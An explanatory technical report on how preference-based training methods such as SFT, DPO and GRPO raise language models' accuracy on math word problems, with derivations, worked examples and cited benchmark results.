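# How preference-based training improves mathematical reasoning in language models

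## Training a model on its right and wrong solutions

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then adjust it in smaller, more targeted rounds. Preference-based training belongs to these later rounds. A developer collects several of the model's solutions to one problem, sorts the better from the worse, and changes the model's parameters to make the better ones more probable relative to the worse. In mathematics, "better" nearly always means that the final answer is correct.

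The gains can be large. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) raised a 70-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on a set of school word problems from 55.6% to 81.6%, using only the roughly 7,500 training problems that come with that set.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call such a model a policy. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the text so far and an action as the choice of the next token. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

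A solution has two parts, a chain of thought (the written reasoning steps) and a final answer. The steps matter a good deal. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to write the answer straight away, accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Many different chains of thought can end in the same answer, so the quantity that counts is a sum over all of them:

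$$p(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y)\ \text{is correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum is the model's success probability $p$ on a problem. A model with $p = 0.25$ solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, and the average of $p$ over a test is the expected score with one sampled attempt per problem. To raise that score, a method has to increase the total probability the model assigns to correct solutions.

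### One problem through the loop

Pang and colleagues quote a typical problem from their training set: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions. Two reach the correct answer, 72. Three stop at 24, which is the figure for May alone. Two double 48 instead of halving it and get 48 + 96 = 144, and one adds 48 to itself and gets 96. A small program extracts the final number from each solution and, without checking the steps, assigns a reward of 1 if the number matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't.

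The developer can pair right solutions with wrong ones (two right and six wrong allow up to twelve pairs) or keep all eight together as a scored group. Either way, an optimiser uses the comparison to adjust the model's parameters slightly. The same happens for thousands of other problems. The updated model then writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

In each round, Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem and formed 10 pairs from them, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They dropped problems on which the model made no mistakes, since those yield no pairs, and added the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones so that every problem had at least one. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, well below what a second round achieved.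 For the last two rounds, they also raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions.

### From checked solutions to an update

The simplest update ignores the wrong solutions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of an example solution and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Lowering this loss means raising the probability of each token in the example, given the tokens that precede it. The example can come from a human author or from the model itself. In the second case the developer keeps the solutions that passed the check and throws the others away, a procedure that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, lists as rejection sampling fine-tuning. For Natalia's clips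 the loss would run over the two solutions that end in 72, and the six wrong ones would have no say. Their probability need not fall, either. Wrong solutions share much of their wording with right ones, and Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the right solutions made the wrong ones more probable too.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both members of a pair. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, in which every solution has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

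$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Before DPO, developers fit a separate network to these scores, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize its score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen earlier copy of itself. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the solutions the policy writes.

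Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate network with some algebra. The best possible policy under that penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each solution by a factor that grows with its score, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. Solving for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every text the model could write. But it is the same for both solutions to one problem, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, with $y_w$ for the preferred solution and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

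$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered a solution's probability relative to the reference model. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the solution ending in 72 about 20 times more probable (a log-ratio of 3) and the one ending in 24 about 1,100 times less probable (a log-ratio of −7). With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket equals 0.1 × (3 − (−7)) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which the optimiser moves the parameters, raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, with a weight that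 is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 in the example.

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on this kind of training. To bring the bracket in the loss to 1, the gap between the two log-ratios must be 1 when $\beta = 1$ but 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and settled on 0.1, with the previous round's model as the reference. They also added an SFT term on the right solution, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap and can fall even while the right solution loses probability.

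The Bradley-Terry model is a slightly odd fit for arithmetic. It assumes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse item, but if the correct answer is 72, it is always preferred to 24. Under the model, a preference that never fails implies an infinite difference in score, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without pairs. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to one problem, each solution gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage, a signed weight for how much better or worse the solution did than its group:

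$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Two right solutions out of eight give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, the wrong solution has an advantage of −2.65 and each right one only +0.38. A solution with the rarer outcome always has an advantage of larger magnitude. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training in that round.

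In the basic version, every token of a solution receives that solution's advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, as in the objective behind DPO. Older algorithms needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 solutions and about 144,000 questions.

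*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of all these methods in the same form, as the gradient of token log-probabilities multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every solution kept for training. In DPO and GRPO, it can be negative, so training can make wrong solutions less likely.

### Who decides which solution is better

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human preferences. People picked the better of two summaries or dialogue replies, and the method had to allow for disagreement among them. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which is cheaper than hiring people to compare solutions. Using that check as the reward in reinforcement learning is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeekMath* used answer checks indirectly, to label the training data for a scoring network that then provided the reward.

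Most of the evidence on mathematics, including every mathematical result so far in this report, relies on checked answers, partly because checking answers by machine costs less than hiring people to judge solutions. Whether human preference data help at all is a separate question. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could label whole solutions by machine, but they had to hire people to judge which steps were sound. Those people produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

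When a program checks only the final answer, a solution that makes two mistakes and reaches the right number by luck earns the same reward as a sound one. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both acknowledge such false positives in their own data. A person who followed the working might catch them.

### Measuring the result

The plainest score is pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. Some experiments sample that attempt and others use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct, and for a problem with success probability $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The trouble is that nobody knows $p$ exactly. Plugging in the observed success rate gives a biased estimate, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out. Their remedy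 is to draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The subtracted fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. For Natalia's clips, with $n = 8$, $c = 2$ and $k = 4$, there are 70 such sets and 15 of them miss, so the estimate is 0.79. The naive formula gives 0.68, and it runs too low on average.

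Majority voting needs no answer key. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

Training can improve pass@1 and majority voting without changing pass@8. Among the eight solutions above, three give 24 and two give the correct answer, 72, so the majority vote is wrong even though pass@8 is 1. If training changes one of the 24s to a 72, pass@1 rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the majority vote becomes correct, while pass@8 stays at 1. *DeepSeekMath* reported this pattern on real tests, where reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k.

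Four sets of problems recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, about 1,000 of them for testing.
- MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, compiled from high-school competitions, has 12,500 problems at five levels of difficulty, 5,000 of them for testing.
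- MATH-500 is the part of the MATH test set that Lightman and colleagues held back after moving the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
- AIME, an American invitational contest, has 15 questions per paper and two papers a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

All four are now too easy to separate the leading models. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. By April 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard scored 98.13% and eleven others scored above 95%, and the firm has stopped running the test on new releases. MATH takes its hardest problems from AIME and similar contests, so it is unlikely to separate these models any better. Leaked problems also make the models harder to compare. *MathArena* (2025) found AIME 2024 significantly contaminated for most leading models. A year later, the same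 project had retired even its tests from the 2025 Putnam competition and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, citing saturation and contamination (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

Older tests are still somewhat useful for research on training methods, because most of the detailed experiments use open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored only 16% on the same AIME leaderboard. A year's AIME has only thirty questions, so one lucky answer raises a model's score by more than three percentage points. Vals AI ran each model eight times for that reason.

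### The puzzle

The check only marks a solution as right or wrong, though the solution may be hundreds of tokens long. It does not identify the step that failed, supply a better one, or introduce new mathematics. One would expect a model trained this way to learn the answers to its training problems and perhaps little else.

Accuracy rises even on problems that the model never trained on. *DeepSeekMath* restricted its reinforcement learning to questions from GSM8K and MATH to see how it affected performance on other benchmarks. Scores rose on the test problems of both GSM8K (from 82.9% to 88.2%) and MATH (from 46.8% to 51.7%), and also on CMATH, a Chinese primary-school test (from 84.6% to 88.8%). Training on more detailed solutions can even produce worse results. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on the full human-written solutions to the GSM8K training problems, which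 contain every step, and got 63.5%, while a single round of learning from pairs reached 73.1%. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the human solutions were also among the winners in those pairs, but most of the solutions in the pairs were the model's own, sorted by whether the last number matched the correct answer.

Training on the problem about Natalia's clips changes parameters that the model also uses on every other problem. Neither the DPO loss nor the GRPO advantage guarantees that the change will help on those problems.

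## How rewarding correct answers raises their probability

Transfer to new problems is easier to explain after a case with no transfer. Suppose there is only one problem, and training can set the probability of each possible solution freely, as if the policy were a table with one entry per solution. A few lines of algebra then give the success probability that a 0/1 reward leads to.

### The best policy for one problem

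Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective that equals the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If a correct solution earns 1 and any other earns 0, the average reward is the probability of success, which is $p$ under the reference model and $q$ under the new policy.

For any given $q$, the cheapest way to get there is to multiply the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, $q/p$, and that of every incorrect solution by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Favouring some correct solutions over others would add to the divergence and earn nothing. The objective then depends only on $p$ and $q$:

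$$q - \beta\left[\,q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The general formula from the previous section gives the same result. With rewards of 1 and 0, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for a correct solution and 1 for an incorrect one, before division by $Z(x)$.

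Suppose a model solves the problem about Natalia's clips in a fifth of its attempts, so its odds of success are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies these odds by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which raises them to 1.85 and the success probability to about 0.65. A stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, gives a probability of only 0.40, and the weak penalty that Pang and colleagues used in their DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$, would give 0.9998. If $p$ is zero, it stays zero whatever the penalty. A real network never assigns a solution a probability of exactly zero, but with $\beta = 0.5$, a one-in-a-million chance still rises only to about seven in a million.

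At this optimum, the relative odds among correct solutions do not change. Suppose the model adds 48 and 24 with probability 0.15 and multiplies 48 by 1.5 with probability 0.05. After training with $\beta = 0.5$, the two probabilities are about 0.49 and 0.16, still a ratio of three to one. The probability of a solution that reaches 72 through two cancelling mistakes grows by the same factor as that of a sound one. The probabilities of incorrect solutions all shrink by a common factor, so the wrong answer 24 remains more likely than 144. Actual training departs from this because it uses only a handful of samples, which tend to be solutions that were already likely.

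### What GRPO's normalisation does

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the optimum. If the policy that wrote the samples has success probability $p$, the rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages for a large group are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

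GRPO with 0/1 rewards therefore contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones, giving more weight to whichever is rarer. Their advantages differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and this gap is always at least 2. In the KL-penalised objective, it replaces the plain reward gap of 1, so for the same $\beta$, GRPO favours correct answers at least twice as strongly as the plain reward does.

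The gap also changes as the policy improves. Mroueh leaves out the clipping rule, keeps the reference model fixed and assumes that each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The success probability after round $n$ then follows from the one before:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

Mroueh adds a tiny constant under the root so that the formula still works at success probabilities of 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting success probability of 0.2, the root is 0.4, the exponent is 2.5 and the factor is 12.2, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 3.05 and the success probability to 0.75. In the next round the root is 0.43, so the exponent drops to 2.32. Because each round applies its factor to the reference model's odds, the success probability falls to 0.72. It then falls to 0.70 and 0.69 and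 settles near 0.68. Without the division by the standard deviation, the same $\beta$ gave 0.40.

Mroueh proves that any such resting point lies above the starting value, because the exponent is always positive, so the factor exceeds 1 and the odds after any round are better than the reference model's. A round can still lower the success probability, as in the fall from 0.75 to 0.72. The sequence may never settle: with $\beta = 5$ and a start of 0.001, the recursion jumps to 0.36, falls to 0.0015 and keeps swinging. There can also be several resting points, and a success probability of 1 is nearly always one of them. In the example with $\beta = 1$, a policy that got above about 0.94 would rise to 1 instead of returning to 0.68.

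To test this theory against real training, Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K for one pass with $\beta = 0.1$, then estimated its success rate on each of the 1,319 test problems from 50 samples. The average rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on some problems rose quickly to 1, others oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly moved, all of which fits the theory. The size of the gain fits much less well. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is at least 20, which multiplies the odds of success by almost 500 million, so the model should have ended up solving almost every time any problem that the reference model solved once in a thousand attempts. The average distance to the predicted resting points shrank during training but levelled off above zero, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The recursion therefore seems better at predicting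 the direction of training than the size of the improvement. The 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also covers variants that mainly follow the most recent policy, as well as noisy feedback, which can hurt learning.

### Which problems get the most weight

A developer trains a model on thousands of problems at once, and an update that helps with one problem may do little for another or even harm it. The choice of algorithm determines which problems' success probabilities count most. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several popular algorithms optimize objectives of the same form, the average over problems of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering a problem correctly and $h$ is an increasing function.

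Their derivation needs only the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Summing it over the correct solutions gives

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the 0/1 reward and the average runs over the policy's own samples. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, adds up $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the samples and divides by their number, so on average it climbs $p$ itself, and $h(p) = p$. Rejection sampling averages over the correct solutions only. This amounts to dividing by $p$, and since $\nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$, it climbs roughly $\log p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO also subtracts the mean reward, but this leaves the average update unchanged: the probabilities of all solutions sum to one, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's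 samples.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $p$. For a single problem, every increasing $h$ reaches its maximum where $p$ does, and a policy flexible enough to solve every problem with certainty would maximise all of them. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard classifiers that scale errors differently and usually perform about equally well. They add that the practical effect is hard to guess when there are many problems and the policy is limited.

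*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for the logarithm. Supervised training of a classifier maximises the log-probability of the right label, and the natural counterpart here is the log of the success probability. It has an expansion in terms of repeated attempts:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

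The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. REINFORCE keeps only the first term of the sum, pass@1. Averaging over the correct solutions among $N$ samples optimises the first $N$ terms, so drawing more samples changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. This is the same update as the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht analysed. The paper's method, MaxRL, adds the incorrect solutions back in to reduce the noise further. It differs from GRPO in one line of code, which divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. With two correct solutions out of eight, MaxRL gives each correct solution an advantage of +3 and each incorrect one −1, while GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58. With seven correct out of eight, the advantages are +0.14 and −1 in MaxRL, and +0.38 and −2.65 in GRPO.

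All these methods multiply $\nabla p$ by a weight that depends only on the success probability. The table gives this weight for problems from very hard to very easy.

| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, first 16 terms | $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

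Suppose one change to the parameters would raise the probability of a correct answer by one percentage point on a problem with $p = 0.05$, and another would raise it by two points on a problem with $p = 0.5$. REINFORCE gives more weight to the second change because it adds more correct answers. The logarithm gives the first change five times as much weight as the second, while GRPO gives the first only slightly more. Of the three, only GRPO gives extra weight to problems that the policy has almost mastered.

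The weights alone can be misleading, because $\nabla p$ is usually small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If training adjusted only the log-odds of success, $p$ would change by $p(1-p)$ per unit change in the log-odds. Multiplying this by GRPO's weight gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* makes the same point for finite groups. With $k$ correct solutions out of $G$, the standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ sets the size of the update, which is largest when half the solutions are correct. For REINFORCE, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, while for $\log p$ it is $1-p$, or 0.99 at the same point.

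GRPO skips a problem when the solutions in its group are all correct or all wrong. If all eight solutions are correct, making them more likely would only reinforce whatever the model happened to sample, because the group has no wrong solutions to take probability from. If all eight are wrong, making them less likely would free some probability, but it could just as well go to other wrong solutions. Groups like these are common on hard problems. At $p = 0.01$, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct solution, as do more than half of groups of 64. Among GRPO's variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which makes the objective $p$ again, and DAPO discards groups that are all correct or all wrong.

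The large weights on rare successes help less than they seem to, because they apply only when a success occurs. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no version of these algorithms can make progress.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of $h$ matters in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests this on image classification, where a developer can also maximise the log-probability of the right label directly. When the initial success probability was low, REINFORCE hardly improved even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to the direct method. With GRPO, a model with 360 million parameters reached its best pass@1 on GSM8K after about 10 passes over the training problems. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, overtook GRPO at around 30 passes and ended higher. The largest runs used models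 of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 problems and 16 solutions per problem. On four mathematics tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in pass@1, and its pass@$k$ was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. The differences were largest when the model had many attempts, as expected from an objective built from pass@$k$.

Davis and Recht admit that they do not know why the arcsine, the objective implied by GRPO's scaling, should be a good choice. Ge, Yin and colleagues defend the scaling as a way to speed up training, whatever the merits of that objective. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, they argue that the spread of rewards on a problem estimates how sharply the objective curves there, so dividing by it gives each problem a suitable step size. They prove that this converges faster than REINFORCE, provided that the gradients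 of different problems are roughly orthogonal, and report that the effect also appears on GSM8K.

### How far GRPO and DPO coincide

With 0/1 rewards, a group of solutions in GRPO can also be treated as a set of pairs like those in DPO. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, rewrite the GRPO objective as a sum over every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution in the group. Each pair contributes the correct solution's clipped probability ratio (new policy to old) minus the incorrect solution's. Every pair in a group has the same weight, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards divided by the number of pairs. In the Natalia's clips example, two correct and six incorrect solutions form twelve pairs, each with a weight of 0.43/12, or 0.036.

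Without clipping, the resemblance to DPO is close. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that both gradients are then weighted sums of the same terms,

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

with $y_w$ correct and $y_l$ incorrect, and that the weights are positive in both cases. For a given pair, the two methods therefore push in the same direction and can differ only in how hard.

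Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, go further and argue that this contrast is the main reason GRPO works. They point to the correlation between solutions to the same problem, rather than the usual explanation that large groups estimate the expected reward more accurately. The gradients of a correct and an incorrect solution have much in common, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the noise they share. With the best coefficient, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance.

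If that is right, two solutions per problem should be enough. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 when exactly one solution is correct, and zero otherwise. Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with groups of 2 and of 16. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.2% to 75.2% with groups of 2 and to 75.9% with groups of 16. The gap was wider on a 2023 American competition when the same model trained on a different problem set, with scores of 64.8% for groups of 2 and 69.7% for groups of 16.

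The experiment also bears on the choice of $h$. In a group of two, a correct solution has an advantage of +1 only if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$. Its average advantage is therefore $1-p$, and that of an incorrect solution is $-p$. These are the rewards minus their mean, with no division by the standard deviation. Ignoring clipping, GRPO with groups of two therefore maximizes $p$ itself, as REINFORCE does. It performed nearly as well as the version that maximizes the arcsine, despite having far fewer samples, so the extra weight on hard and easy problems cannot have contributed much in these runs. Wu and colleagues leave open whether dividing by the standard deviation helps.

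*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that GRPO is provably different from DPO. The proof is a counterexample with four solutions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If only the first two form a group, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If all four form a group, the difference between the same two solutions is about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two solutions depends only on those solutions and the problem. Gaikwad's example uses graded rewards, but the difference in advantage also changes with the group when rewards are 0 or 1. A correct solution's advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by 2 in an evenly split group, by 2.3 when two of eight solutions are correct, and by 3.0 when only one is.

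Both results hold because they use different definitions of equivalence. The equivalence proofs concern the direction of each pair's contribution and allow any positive weight, whereas Gaikwad counts two methods as the same only if the weight depends on the problem alone. The weights matter once training adds up many pairs, because changing them can change the direction of the total. The phrase "Secretly DPO" in the full title of *It Takes Two* is therefore a fair description of a single pair but too strong for a training run.

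The KL-penalised reward also has a stopping point, which DPO lacks when every pair has a clear winner. In the KL-penalised optimum for one problem, the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ of every correct solution exceeds that of every incorrect one by exactly $1/\beta$. This makes the bracket in the DPO loss equal to 1 and the loss 0.31, as in the worked example of the previous section, but DPO still pushes the log-ratios further apart with a weight of 0.27. IPO, one of the variants that Gaikwad analyses, replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance of the bracket from 1, so for pairs of correct and incorrect solutions its minimum is at the KL-penalised optimum.

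### One problem at a time

The exponential reweighting and Mroueh's recursion both assume that the policy can represent any probability distribution. Under that assumption, the probabilities for each problem are independent, so training on the problem about Natalia's clips would not change the model's answers to any other problem. Yet Mroueh measured the gain from 21% to 37.5% on test problems that the model had not trained on. The recursion describes how success could rise on a training problem, but it does not explain this gain.

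In a real network, where all problems share parameters, a small step of size $\eta$ on problem $x$ changes the success probability on another problem $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta p(x') \approx \eta\; h'(p(x))\;\nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla p(x')$$

The factor $h'(p(x))$ is the weight from the table above. The dot product measures how much training on each of the two problems moves the parameters in the same direction. It can be positive, zero or negative, and the reward does not determine its sign. Under the orthogonality assumption in the proof by Ge and colleagues, it would be close to zero, and training on one problem would barely affect the others. Whether it is positive depends on what the network computes when it solves the two problems and on which tokens in the solutions the update changes.

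## Training on pairs of whole solutions, and why the preferred one can lose probability

The same dot product matters within a single pair. A correct and an incorrect solution to one problem depend on the same parameters and share much of their wording, so an update that makes the incorrect one less probable can do the same to the correct one. Pang and colleagues observed this in 2024 when they trained one model on the same solutions with several different losses.

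### The same solutions under different losses

Their model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. To form 10 pairs from its 30 solutions to each problem, Pang and colleagues went through the correct and incorrect ones in parallel, starting a list again when it ran out. Their loss for a pair was the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

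The second term is the SFT loss on the correct solution, divided by the solution's length in tokens. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
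| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6% |

DPO alone did worse than SFT, even though DPO trained on both correct and incorrect solutions and SFT trained only on correct ones. Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 points, to 73.1%. Running SFT before DPO did not give the same gain, and running SFT before training with the combined loss left accuracy at 73.1%. After four rounds, a single greedy answer was correct more often than the original model's majority vote over 32 samples, which scored 70.7%.

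On the harder MATH problems, plain DPO did not help. The model started at 12.5% and scored 12.4% after DPO, or 10.5% after SFT followed by DPO. SFT alone reached 16.8%, while the combined loss reached 17.7%, 19.9% and 20.8% over three successive rounds. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the model started at 77.8% and reached 79.8% with SFT and 82.8% with DPO. Three rounds of the combined loss raised it to 86.7%.

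Pang and colleagues also tracked the average log-probability of the chosen (correct) and rejected solutions during training on GSM8K. Under SFT on the chosen solutions, both rose and stayed close together. Plain DPO improved accuracy and widened the gap between them, but it made the chosen solutions less probable, especially when training started from the SFT model. Only the combined loss made the chosen solutions more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

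### A loss that depends only on the gap

In the first section's worked example, log-ratios of 3 and −7 gave a DPO loss of 0.31. Log-ratios of −5 and −15 have the same gap, so they give the same loss, even though the correct solution is about 150 times less probable than under the reference model.

Certain preferences make this worse. From the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, the odds between two solutions are

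$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\; e^{-(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$$

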